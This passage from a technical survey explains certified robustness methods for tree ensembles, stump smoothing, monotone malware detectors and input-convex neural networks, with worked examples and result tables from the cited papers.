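Boosting builds an ensemble one tree at a time, choosing each new tree to reduce the errors of those before it. Andriushchenko and Hein use the exponential loss exp(−yF(x)), where F is the score and the label y is 1 or −1. The robust loss is the largest value of this loss that an attacker can cause. Since the loss falls as yF rises, the robust loss equals

exp(−min yF(x + δ)), with the minimum taken over all ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

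The stump certificate computes this minimum exactly, so training needs no simulated attacks. In the example above, with y = 1, the ordinary loss is exp(−1.9) ≈ 0.15 and the robust loss is exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61.

A new stump has a feature, a threshold and two outputs, one for each side of the threshold. The algorithm chooses them in three steps.

1. It fixes a feature and a threshold and finds the best outputs. A training example farther than ε from the threshold always stays on its side, while the attacker can place a closer one on either side. For any fixed choice by the attacker, the loss is convex in the two outputs, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. Adjusting the outputs in turn therefore finds the best pair.
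2. It repeats this for other thresholds. The set of examples that can cross changes only at thresholds exactly ε above or below a training value, so n examples give at most 2n candidates per feature. If neighbouring thresholds have equal loss, the algorithm takes the middle of the range.
3. It repeats the search for every feature and keeps the stump with the lowest robust loss.

Robust boosting can choose a different feature from ordinary boosting. Suppose one feature separates the classes perfectly, but most examples lie within 0.01 of the threshold. Another feature puts 2% of the examples on the wrong side and leaves the rest at least 0.2 from its threshold. Ordinary boosting would tend to choose the first feature. With ε = 0.1, however, an attacker could push most examples across its threshold, so robust boosting would choose the second.

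For deeper trees, the exact minimum takes too much computation, so Andriushchenko and Hein use the sum of per-tree minima for the existing ensemble and grow the new tree one split at a time. An example near a threshold can end up on either side, so it counts in both branches. Once the tree is grown, the algorithm removes splits where necessary so that each new tree lowers the bound on the robust loss. For n examples, the running time grows as n², compared with n log n for XGBoost, a standard program for boosted trees.

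The next table gives clean accuracy and exact robust accuracy for depth-4 trees on two-class problems. Andriushchenko and Hein checked robustness with the integer program.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Ordinary trees: clean | Ordinary trees: robust | Robust trees: clean | Robust trees: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 99.3% | 19.0% | 99.3% | 93.4% |
| RNA sequences (cod-rna) | 0.025 | 96.6% | 62.4% | 93.1% | 78.7% |
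| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 99.6% | 10.4% | 99.3% | 96.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, sandal or sneaker | 0.1 | 98.3% | 0.2% | 96.4% | 92.0% |
| Traffic signs, limit of 30 or 70 | 8/255 | 85.8% | 68.6% | 86.2% | 79.1% |

Training on the easily computed bound also makes it tight. For the ordinary trees on the MNIST task, this bound, the sum of per-tree minima, certifies no images, although 10.4% are robust. For the robust trees, it certifies 95.9%, and the exact figure is 96.2%. With stumps, training on the stump-by-stump bound gave almost the same robust accuracy as training on the exact loss and took about a quarter of the time.

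The thresholds help explain why. On MNIST, almost all of the robust trees' thresholds were between 0.3 and 0.7, while ordinary training put many close to 0 or 1. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1, so with ε = 0.3 an attacker can't push them across a threshold in the middle range. When few thresholds are within reach, the trees' minima rarely conflict.

To handle ten classes, Andriushchenko and Hein trained one ensemble per class to separate that class from the other nine. They allowed tree depths of up to 30 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and up to 4 on CIFAR-10. They reported upper bounds on robust test error, which is the share of test images that are misclassified or not robust.

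| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy | Robust test error | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 97.3% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 85.9% | 23.2% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 41.5% | 74.7% | 25.3% |

On all three datasets, the upper bound equals the lower bound found by searching for attacks, so a tighter certificate would not improve the results. The errors on CIFAR-10 come from the classifier itself, which misclassifies more than half of the unperturbed photographs. Each split in a tree tests a single pixel value, which gives little information about what a photograph shows. In 2019 these results were competitive with most certified neural networks, though ℓ∞-distance networks have since reached 40% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same radius. Andriushchenko and Hein took the comparison as a sign that certified networks of the time were so constrained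 that they performed no better than simple rules about single pixels. They recommend their trees mainly for tabular data.

### Robust splits in single trees and forests

Boosting chooses each tree based on the others, but a robust splitting rule can also build a tree independently. When scoring a candidate split, the rule accounts for examples that an attacker could move across the threshold. GROOT, by Vos and Verwer, is one such method. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) explain in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* that GROOT makes the best possible choice at each split with only a constant amount of extra work per candidate. A single GROOT tree can be verified exactly in linear time, but a random forest of GROOT trees needs a verifier for ensembles.

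Gerlach and colleagues compared eight training methods on six tabular datasets. For each dataset, they chose an ℓ∞ radius at which they aimed to have attacks succeed against about 10% of an ordinary forest's correct predictions. Each cell below gives median clean accuracy, median robust accuracy and training time.

| Dataset and radius | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest | Robust boosted stumps |
|---|---|---|---|
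| Ionosphere, 0.04 | 92%, 83%, 0.2 s | 94%, 92%, 0.5 s | 92%, 90%, 36 s |
| Malware prediction, 0.007 | 58%, 41%, 0.6 s | 59%, 58%, 3.2 s | 60%, 60%, 442 s |
| Card fraud, 0.00015 | 77%, 10%, 0.3 s | 77%, 76%, 2.5 s | 78%, 78%, 2,823 s |

GROOT forests were nearly as robust as boosted stumps and trained far faster. On the fraud data, the ordinary forest lost much more than the intended 10% of its correct predictions, so the radius chosen with one set of forests poorly predicted the robustness of another. The boosted stumps had identical clean and robust accuracies, but so would a classifier that always predicts the more common class, because no attack can change its answer. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some of the ordinary boosted trees gained robustness on the fraud data by predicting the majority class more often.

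GROOT forests were faster to train than robust boosted stumps but slower to verify. The forests took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train, while the stumps were about 10 times faster to verify than to train. These figures understate the advantage of stumps, because Gerlach and colleagues ran the general integer program on every model, even though the exact sorting method would have been enough for stumps. They also found that verification time grew roughly exponentially with both the depth and the number of trees. On the larger datasets, deeper ordinary forests also tended to be less robust.

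### Attacks measured in other norms

The exact stump certificate relies on the attacker being able to change every feature independently. Under ℓ1 or ℓ2, a larger change to one feature means the others can change less. In *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked out how this affects the difficulty of verification.

| Model | ℓ0 attack | ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
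|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | linear | linear | linear |
| Ensemble of stumps | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Ensemble of trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The ℓ0 case is easy because the attacker can change a chosen feature by any amount. For each feature, the algorithm finds the largest possible drop in the score, then adds up the k largest drops. In the three-stump example, changing x₁ lowers the score by at most 1.4 and changing x₂ lowers it by at most 0.8. After one change the score is still at least 1.9 − 1.4 = 0.5, so the prediction is robust to any change in a single feature, but two changes can bring the score to −0.3.

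Under ℓ1 or ℓ2, the attacker has to choose which thresholds to cross. Crossing one lowers the score by a fixed amount and adds |threshold − x|^p to a total that must not exceed ε^p, so this is again a knapsack problem. In the example, the attacker has to cross both x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, so the exact radius is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 in ℓ1 and √(0.01 + 0.09) ≈ 0.32 in ℓ2.

For larger ensembles, Wang and colleagues divide the attacker's budget into small steps and go through the features one at a time. For each amount of budget used, they record the lowest score the attacker could have reached. They always round in the attacker's favour, so the result is a valid lower bound. In tests under ℓ1 with 20 stumps on five datasets, the certified accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the exact figure, and the method was 40 to 120 times faster than the integer program.

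When the perturbation set is an ℓ1 or ℓ2 ball, the clique method for tree ensembles also has to measure the distance from the input to the intersection of the leaves' boxes, because the ball is not itself a box. For example, with an ℓ1 ball of radius 1 around the origin, one leaf may require x₁ to be at least 0.8 and another may require x₂ to be at least 0.8. The two boxes overlap and the attacker can reach either leaf, but reaching both at once takes an ℓ1 change of 1.6, which exceeds the radius.

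A classifier can be robust in one norm and extremely vulnerable in another. Wang and colleagues took stumps trained for ℓ∞ robustness with Andriushchenko and Hein's method and tested them against attackers who could change one feature by any amount. The share of test examples that were both correctly classified and robust to this attack was 4.4% on the breast-cancer data, zero on the diabetes data, and 73.6% on MNIST 2s versus 6s. These results are exact, so they reflect real vulnerability rather than a weak certificate.

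Training an ensemble against attacks in one norm can make it less robust in others. Kantchelian and colleagues trained a boosted ensemble on digits with up to 28 altered pixels, generating more than 11 million attacked images over 1,000 rounds. The new ensemble appeared more robust than every other model under ℓ0, but less robust than the original ensemble under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The solver could not finish on the new ensemble, so the measured distances to its nearest adversarial examples are only upper bounds. The ℓ0 gain may be smaller than it appears, and the losses in the other norms are at least as large as measured.

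### Smoothing without sampling

Randomized smoothing covers ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but it normally relies on sampling. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller et al., 2022) computes the class probabilities exactly for stumps. The noise in each feature is independent, so the outputs of the per-feature functions are independent too. The algorithm starts with the probability of each output for the first feature, then adds the other features one at a time, updating the probability of every possible total. Rounding the stumps' outputs to a grid, typically of 100 values, keeps the number of totals manageable.

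In the three-stump example, suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.2. The score is negative only if both x₁ falls below 0.5 (probability 0.309) and x₂ falls below 0.2 (probability 0.067). The first class therefore has probability 1 − 0.309 × 0.067 ≈ 0.979. The earlier formula for Gaussian smoothing gives a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.2 × Φ⁻¹(0.979) ≈ 0.41. This exceeds the original ensemble's exact radius of 0.32 because the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which has a different decision boundary.

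Training also accounts for the noise exactly. Each leaf outputs the share of class-1 examples, with every example weighted by its probability of landing in that leaf. On the breast-cancer data with noise of standard deviation 1, this gave 86.1% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 75.2% for training on randomly sampled noise and 25.5% for training without noise. Horváth and colleagues also adapted boosting to focus on examples that the ensemble does not yet certify.

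The next table compares their boosted models with the results that Wang and colleagues reported for certified training under ℓ1 and ℓ2.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Wang and colleagues: clean | Wang and colleagues: certified | Smoothed stumps: clean | Smoothed stumps: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | ℓ1, 1.0 | 98.5% | 64.2% | 100% | 83.9% |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | ℓ1, 1.0 | 92.3% | 66.5% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
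| Breast cancer | ℓ2, 0.7 | 91.2% | 60.6% | 100% | 82.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, sandal or sneaker | ℓ2, 0.4 | 75.5% | 51.5% | 91.0% | 84.5% |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | ℓ2, 0.8 | 86.3% | 23.0% | 96.3% | 89.6% |

The two approaches use different models and training, so the table does not isolate the effect of the certificate. But computing the probabilities exactly does help by itself. On an MNIST task, it gave an average certified radius 33% larger than estimating them from 100,000 random samples per image, and certification took less than a millisecond. The method doesn't extend to general tree ensembles, because different trees can use the same features, which makes their outputs dependent.

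Tabular data often mixes numerical features with categorical ones, such as occupation, for which a small change has no meaning. Horváth and colleagues certify both kinds together against an attacker who can change up to k categorical features in any way and the numerical features by a limited ℓ2 distance. They add noise only to the numerical features. For the categorical features, they find the k changes that worsen the score most and shift the whole distribution of total scores by the combined effect of those changes.

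On Adult, a census dataset with eight categorical features, the reported balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, is 77.5% without an attack, 68.1% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and 53.9% if the attacker can also change one category. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% at every radius, so the joint guarantee for a radius of 0.5 and one changed category is worth little. At a radius of 0.25 with one changed category, balanced accuracy is 61.7%. On a second dataset, about credit, changing one category reduces balanced accuracy from 74.1% to 52.7% even if the numerical features stay fixed.

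## Monotone classifiers against attacks that only add features

A limit on the size of a change suits photographs, because a heavily altered photograph no longer looks the same to a person, but it does not suit malware (malicious software). Users don't inspect a program file's contents before running it, so a malware author can add any amount of material as long as the program still works.

Removing features from malware is harder than adding them. Ransomware, for example, has to read and write the victim's files, so its author can't simply delete those operations. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) bases its threat model on this difference. The attacker knows the detector completely and can make any number of easy changes, such as importing library functions that the program never uses.

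*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) traces attacks that only add features back to 2005, when Lowd and Meek got spam past filters by adding words common in legitimate email. Šrndić and Laskov later added content to malicious PDF files, which lowered the median score given by PDFrate, a malware detector, from nearly 100% to about 33%.

### Why additions cannot lower the score

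Suppose a detector represents a program as a list x of features, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. We write x ≤ x′ if x′ has every feature that x has. A score f is monotone if x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Let the detector flag a program as malicious when its score is at least τ. If it flags x and the attacker only adds features to get x′, then x ≤ x′ and

f(x′) ≥ f(x) ≥ τ,

so it also flags x′. The proof puts no limit on the number of additions, so the certificate has no norm or radius.

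For example, an Android detector might add up weights for the permissions that an app requests and flag any app with a total of at least 2.

| Permission | Ordinary weight | Monotone weight |
|---|---|---|
| Send text messages | +2 | +2 |
| Read contacts | +1 | +1 |
| Set wallpaper | −1 | 0 |
| Control vibration | −1 | 0 |

A malicious app that requests the first two permissions scores 3 with either set of weights. If its author also requests the other two, the ordinary score falls to 1 and the app evades detection. The monotone score stays at 3, and no further request can reduce it.

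The certificate covers only malicious predictions. An attacker who wants a false alarm can still add suspicious features to a harmless program, though Incer and colleagues expect attackers to have less reason to do so. Herzog and colleagues also warn that monotonicity does not stop an attacker from corrupting the training data in this way.

### Why benign evidence cannot count

A legitimate messaging app might request all four permissions. The ordinary weights give it a score of 1 and correctly classify it as harmless, but the monotone weights give it 3 and cause a false alarm. The monotone detector can't use the wallpaper and vibration permissions as evidence that the app is harmless, because malware could request them too.

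If a harmless program has every feature of a malicious one, a monotone detector must score the harmless program at least as high, so it either misses the malware or raises a false alarm, however it is trained. More detailed features make such overlaps rarer. Herzog and colleagues found that this problem affects 32% of the malware in their Android data when the detector uses 10,000 features, 14% with 100,000, and 3% with every available string.

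A monotone classifier can use evidence of harmlessness that attackers can't easily fake if a feature records the absence of that evidence. For example, a signature from a well-known software company suggests that a program is harmless, so Incer and colleagues set a feature to 1 when that signature is missing. An attacker can strip a signature, which changes the feature to 1, but should find it hard to obtain one.

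### Three ways to enforce monotonicity

A neural network is monotone if its weights are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease, as with ReLU. Raising an input then cannot lower any later value. The biases can have either sign because they do not depend on the input. Training can reset negative weights to zero after each step, or compute each weight as ln(1 + e^θ), which is positive for every θ.

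In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) notes that a network with non-negative weights learns a monotone Boolean function. The paper then relaxes the restriction to improve accuracy. Fleshman and colleagues also tested non-negative weights in 2018. Herzog and colleagues report that the restriction stopped every evasion of their linear models and almost every evasion of their neural network.

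The restriction has to cover every layer. When Herzog and colleagues applied it only to the output layer of an Android detector, an attack with access to the weights still succeeded every time, because added features could lower the values entering that layer.

In boosted trees, the branch for larger feature values at each split must never lead to a lower output than the other branch. Later splits could reverse the order of the two initial outputs, so XGBoost, which Incer and colleagues used, passes limits down the tree. For example, if the branches start with outputs of 0.2 and 0.6, a limit of 0.4 keeps all later outputs at or below 0.4 in the first branch and at or above 0.4 in the second. A sum of monotone trees is monotone, so the certificate avoids the NP-complete verification problem for general tree ensembles.

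Another approach uses max-pooling: a network turns each feature separately into a vector, and the model keeps the largest value in each position. Suppose the feature for sending text messages has vector (0.9, 0.1) and the one for reading contacts has (0.3, 0.6), so the pooled vector is (0.9, 0.6). Adding a feature with vector (0.2, 0.4) changes nothing, and adding one with (0.1, 0.8) raises the second entry to 0.8. No addition can lower either entry, so a final layer with non-negative weights makes the score monotone. The network that produces the vectors can have weights of any sign.

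### Features that additions cannot lower

A monotone score gives no protection if adding to a file can lower one of the file's features. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) state the condition for any set of transformations. If the attacker can turn program P into P′, every feature of P′ must be at least as large as the same feature of P. A monotone score on such features is robust to those transformations.

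Adding content to a file can't lower a count, but it can lower a ratio or a value in a histogram. If 30 of a file's 100 text strings look suspicious, the suspicious share is 30%. Adding 200 harmless strings cuts the share to 10%, while the count stays at 30. Additions can also lower features based on sequences, because an attacker can insert a harmless system call between two suspicious ones.

Incer and colleagues started with about 200,000 features of Windows programs in 13 categories and kept about half of them, from 8 categories. They dropped network addresses and other features that an attacker can change freely. They also redesigned several of those that they kept:

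- **Imports.** An attacker can easily load a library while the program runs instead of listing it in the file. One feature now covers both methods.
- **Packers.** These tools hide a program's contents. Switching from one packer to another would lower the first packer's feature, so a single feature records whether the program uses any packer.
- **File operations.** Each count became a series of yes-or-no features for whether the program performs at least 2, 4, 8 or more operations of that type.

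A running program's log only grows, so it suits a monotone score. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) describes a classifier in which new log lines can raise the estimated probability of malware but never lower it. Harmless activity therefore can't cancel earlier evidence, and an alarm raised early stays on as the program continues.

### The cost on Windows programs

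Incer and colleagues tested their detector on more than 1.1 million programs that the scanning service VirusTotal examined between 2011 and 2014. They trained on scans made before a chosen date, tested on the next 40,000 scans, and repeated this for five dates. On average, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of the malware with a false-alarm rate of 1.0%. Ordinary boosted trees using all the features caught 74.6% with a false-alarm rate of 0.9%.

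Incer and colleagues call this gap of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. It reflects both the monotone constraint and the discarding of half the features, and their comparison does not separate the two effects.

The gap shrank as the detectors aged. When trained on scans up to March 2013 and tested on programs from June 2014, the monotone detector had a detection rate of 44.3% and the ordinary one 46.6%. Their false-alarm rates had risen to 4.6% and 3.8%, respectively. Regular retraining therefore matters for both kinds.

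### Learning suitable features from attacks

Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that every robust classifier can be written as a monotone classifier applied to suitably processed features. As a simple case, suppose no allowed transformation can change a classifier's prediction from malicious to benign. The processing step can output 1 for a malicious prediction and 0 for a benign one, so no allowed transformation can lower this feature. A final step that returns the feature unchanged is monotone.

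The processing step here is the entire original classifier. The theorem therefore shows that monotone classifiers with the right features can match any robust classifier, but not how to find those features.

ERDALT, a method by Gimenez and colleagues, uses examples of attacks to learn how to process the features. For example, an attacker might replace calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to an equivalent, CreateFileEx. Each replacement lowers one count by 1 and raises the other by 1, so a monotone score computed from the original counts isn't safe. The sum of the two counts doesn't change, so a monotone score can use it safely.

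ERDALT finds such combinations with a linear layer that feeds a monotone network. During training, a penalty discourages the layer from giving a negative output for any feature change seen in the example attacks. If every possible transformation changes the features by one of a finite set of known vectors, and the layer gives a non-negative output for all of them, the detector is robust to any sequence of transformations. This is because the layer is linear, so the effect of a sequence is a sum of non-negative effects.

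These conditions rarely hold exactly. A real attacker may use transformations that are missing from the examples, and a penalty does not guarantee non-negative outputs even for those in the examples. Gimenez and colleagues therefore describe ERDALT as only empirically robust.

They trained it with 1,033 attacked programs and used EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features that includes histograms. They then ran eight automated attacks on 200 detected malware samples, limiting each attack to 60 seconds. In the table, AUC is the chance that a random malicious program scores higher than a random harmless one.

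| Model | Features | AUC | Samples never evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Monotone network | 40 chosen by hand | 69.0% | 100% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 76.2% | 100% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | EMBER | 85.5% | 100% |
| Random forest | EMBER, without features that the example attacks lowered | 95.2% | 100% |

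On the original EMBER features, the monotone network was easier to evade than the ordinary one. Using hand-picked features restored the guarantee but left too little information for good detection. ERDALT detected malware much better, but an ordinary random forest beat it on both detection and resistance to evasion once Gimenez and colleagues removed the vulnerable features.

The random forest has no proof of robustness. Even with no successful attacks on 200 samples, the true evasion rate could be as high as about 1.5% (at 95% confidence), and a stronger attack could succeed more often.

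### The weakness against deletions

A monotone classifier gives its lowest score to a program with no features. Unless it flags everything, it classifies that empty program as harmless, so an attacker who could delete every feature would always evade detection. In practice, the risk depends on how much an attacker can delete before the malware stops working.

*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studied this for PDF files. A PDF is a tree of objects, and the paper's detectors use 3,514 yes-or-no features, spread across 42 main branches, to record which paths occur in the tree. The threat model limits how many branches an attacker can alter, but allows any insertions or any deletions within them.

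They compared monotone boosted trees with neural networks trained using a form of bound propagation that tracks how each neuron depends on the input. They trained one network against insertions and deletions in a single branch, and another against those changes plus insertions in all 42 branches. The last four columns give certified accuracy on malicious test files.

| Model | False alarms | Insert, 1 branch | Insert, 42 branches | Delete, 1 branch | Delete, 2 branches |
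|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 0% | 0% | 90.3% | 49.8% |
| Monotone, 1,000 trees | 1.78% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Network trained for one-branch changes | 0.56% | 91.9% | 0% | 99.7% | 85.3% |
| Network also trained for 42-branch insertions | 1.89% | 99.0% | 89.0% | 99.0% | 58.6% |

The monotone trees resist unlimited insertions but have almost no guarantee against deletions. The ordinary network has the opposite pattern, plausibly because it flags most files unless they contain signs that they are harmless, which an attacker can add by insertion but not by deletion. The last network has substantial guarantees against both, but its false-alarm rate is about as high as the monotone trees'.

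Many deletions remove the malicious code itself, so the low figures for deletions do not show that real malware can evade detection that easily. An integer program found feature changes that let all 3,416 malicious test files evade the monotone trees, with at most 15 changes per file. But when Chen and colleagues turned the altered features back into PDFs, none was still malicious.

They then designed an attack that moves the malicious code to another part of the file where it still runs. Combined with deletions, this attack defeated a monotone model with 100 trees on every file tested, with at most 10 feature changes. A sandbox confirmed that the altered files were still malicious. An attack adapted to the network trained for one-branch changes needed at least 263 feature changes. The network with additional insertion training still detected 44% of the files after three weeks of attacks.

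Monotonicity helps when an attacker hides malicious code in a harmless document. The new file keeps the features of the malicious code and adds those of the document, so a monotone classifier that would flag the code alone also flags the new file. In a test with 250 such files, the 100-tree monotone model detected 48.8% and the network trained for all three kinds of change detected 50.8%. The ordinary network and the network trained only for one-branch changes detected none.

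### Recovering accuracy with max-pooling

Herzog and colleagues use max-pooling to reduce the accuracy lost to monotonicity. Their detector, MalSets, works on strings extracted from Android apps, such as permissions and the names of system functions. Detectors usually keep a fixed list of strings from the training data and ignore all others. In the Android data used to test MalSets, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had not appeared in the training year.

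MalSets instead passes every string through a general text encoder, which can represent strings that were not in its training data. A small network reduces each encoding to a vector of 200 numbers. Max-pooling combines these vectors, and a final layer with non-negative weights computes the score.

The test used 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. Each detector trained on the 2021 apps and then received 400 newly labelled apps a month. The table gives each detector's F1 over the last 30 months. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of malware detected and the share of alarms that are correct.

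| Model | F1 without constraint | F1 when monotone | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5% | 23.6% | 23% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 37% |
| Neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% | 65% |
| Max-pooling, list of 10,000 strings | 45.7% | 36.9% | 19% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% | 20% |

MalSets scores 14.5 points higher than the monotone boosted trees and about as high as several ordinary detectors, though the best ordinary detector reached 43.6%. But it scores about 10 points lower than the same model without the monotone final layer. Its absolute performance is also modest. If it detected 38.4% of the malware, for example, 38.4% of its alarms would be correct.

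Max-pooling explains only part of the improvement. Herzog and colleagues argue that in a monotone model that sums contributions, many weak signals can look like one strong signal, whereas a maximum keeps only the strongest. But replacing the maximum with a sum of non-negative vectors reduced F1 only from 38.4% to 36.3%, still far above the neural network's 13.1%. Other differences, such as the separate processing of each feature and the training procedure, must account for most of that gap.

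A high F1 doesn't require the text encoder either. With a fixed list of 100,000 strings and no text encoder, monotone max-pooling reached an F1 of 40.5%, slightly higher than MalSets, but MalSets had more reliable confidence scores.

To test robustness, Herzog and colleagues simulated transplanting up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps into each malicious one. Their five attacks ranged from choosing pieces at random to using knowledge of the model to always choose the piece that lowered the score most. The strongest attack evaded ten of the eleven ordinary detectors in at least 95.7% of cases and the eleventh in 64.4%. One of those ten was a large-spread tree ensemble, which is easy to verify against norm-bounded attacks but has no protection against unlimited additions.

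No attack evaded any monotone detector, as the proof guarantees. When attacked apps also entered the monthly retraining, MalSets' F1 stayed at 38.4%, while its unconstrained version's fell from 48.1% to 36.7%. The unconstrained version's F1 fell to 30.3% when the attacker also tried to keep the apps out of the sample that analysts label. The attacks in these tests only added features, so the results give no evidence about attackers who delete or disguise malicious features.

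### Using a monotone detector alongside an ordinary one

An operator can combine the two kinds of detector by flagging a program if either one does. Incer and colleagues combined a monotone detector that caught 56% of the malware with an ordinary one that caught 69%. Together they caught 73%, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. An attacker limited to additions cannot hide the 56% but may be able to hide the other 17%. At a similar false-alarm rate, the monotone detector alone catches about 62%, so the combination catches more malware overall but guarantees detection of less.

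Microsoft reports that it introduced its first monotone models in its Defender antivirus product in late 2018, citing the work of Incer and colleagues, and later had three in use. The monotone models detect less malware overall than Microsoft's ordinary models, so it runs the two kinds together. According to Microsoft, on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of the monotone models blocks malware that its other models would miss. Microsoft does not give a false-alarm rate.

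Microsoft's examples also show that attackers can sometimes fake evidence that a file is harmless, even when that evidence seems hard to obtain. Some have impersonated registered businesses to get trusted certificates for signing their malware. Microsoft's monotone models ignore certificates, so a fraudulent one doesn't lower the score. Incer and colleagues' signature features would resist this attack only if the fraudulent signer was not on the list of trusted companies.

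Microsoft combines its models through another learned classifier instead of flagging a program whenever one model does. Such a system keeps the monotone guarantee only if an alarm from a monotone model is enough by itself to block a program. Otherwise, an attacker might evade detection by adding features that lower the non-monotone models' scores.

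## Convex networks and certificates for one class

A monotone detector protects only malicious predictions, and only against attackers who add features. A classifier with a convex score also protects only one of its two classes, but its certificate covers every change up to a certain size, including deletions.

Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, call the class that needs protection the sensitive class. In a spam filter this is spam, because spammers want their messages to pass as legitimate and gain nothing when the filter blocks ordinary mail. Pfrommer (2023), in a short article on the same work with the same title, lists similar cases such as phishing websites, false insurance claims and automated social media accounts. Protecting one class is not enough if someone gains from the opposite error, such as a competitor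 who wants a filter to block a company's newsletters.

A filter that labels everything as spam is perfectly robust on the sensitive class but useless. Certified accuracy on one class therefore means little without the clean accuracy on the other. Before comparing methods, Pfrommer and colleagues adjust each classifier's threshold until its clean accuracy is about the same on both classes.

### Building a convex network

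A function f is convex if, for any two inputs x and y and any t between 0 and 1,

f(tx + (1 − t)y) ≤ t f(x) + (1 − t) f(y).

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, designed convex networks to make predictions by minimising a network's output over some of its inputs, for example to fill in the missing part of an image. Convexity helps with this because any local minimum is also a global minimum. Their purpose was unrelated to robustness.

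Each layer of an input-convex network computes

z′ = σ(Wz + Vx + b),

where z is the previous layer's output, x is the original input and σ is the activation function. The weights W between hidden layers must be non-negative, and σ must be convex and never decrease, as is true of ReLU. The weights V on the direct connections from the input can have either sign, and so can the biases b. The first layer has only the Vx and b terms.

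The proof that the output is convex goes layer by layer.

1. In the first layer, each neuron's sum is a linear function of x plus a constant, which is convex.
2. If a neuron's sum u is convex, so is σ(u). Because u is convex and σ never decreases, σ(u(tx + (1 − t)y)) ≤ σ(t u(x) + (1 − t) u(y)). Because σ is convex, the right-hand side is at most t σ(u(x)) + (1 − t) σ(u(y)).
3. The next layer adds up these convex functions with non-negative weights, then adds a linear function of x. The result is again convex, so step 2 applies to it, and so on up to the output.

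A negative weight in a later layer would invalidate step 3, because multiplying a convex function by a negative number makes it concave. For example, 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals 1 − |x|, which has a peak at zero.

An ordinary network can carry the input x forward through a hidden layer as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), but this needs a negative weight, which the constraint rules out. Amos and colleagues therefore connect the input directly to every layer. *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2024) notes that these networks can approximate any convex function as closely as desired, given enough neurons and layers.

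### The tangent certificate

Let g be a convex score, with the sensitive class predicted when g(x) > 0. A convex function lies on or above each of its tangent planes, and Hölder's inequality limits how far the tangent plane can fall:

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ ≥ g(x) − ‖∇g(x)‖q ‖δ‖p.

The score therefore stays positive for every change smaller than

g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖q.

For example, g(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1 is positive outside a circle of radius 1. At (2, 0), the score is 3 and the gradient is (4, 0), so the certified ℓ2 radius is 3/4 = 0.75. The true distance to the circle is 1. The certified radius is smaller because the tangent plane falls at a constant rate of 4, while the function's slope shrinks from 4 to 2 on the way to the circle.

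The same gradient gives a radius in every ℓp norm. The next table lists these radii for the point (1.5, 1.5), where the score is 3.5 and the gradient is (3, 3).

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of the gradient | Certified radius | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 3 | 1.17 | 1.59 |
| ℓ2 | 4.24 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
| ℓ∞ | 6 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

The margin certificate for Lipschitz networks would not certify any radius here, because g gets steeper without limit away from the origin and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. The tangent certificate still works because it needs only the slope at x.

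The radius depends on the score as well as on the decision boundary. The function √(x₁² + x₂²) − 1 has the same boundary as g, but its slope is 1 everywhere outside the circle, so it gives a radius of exactly 1 at (2, 0). In general, if the score is the Euclidean distance to a convex region, the ℓ2 certificate is exact.

An exact radius can also be computed for other convex scores, but this takes more computation. The inputs with g ≤ 0 form a convex set, and finding the nearest point of a convex set is a convex optimisation problem. Amos and colleagues show that minimising an input-convex ReLU network is a linear program, and the same formulation can give the exact ℓ1 or ℓ∞ radius. For ordinary ReLU networks, the corresponding problem is NP-hard. But Amos and colleagues consider the linear program impractical for their own tasks, and the tangent certificate takes only one forward and one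 backward pass.

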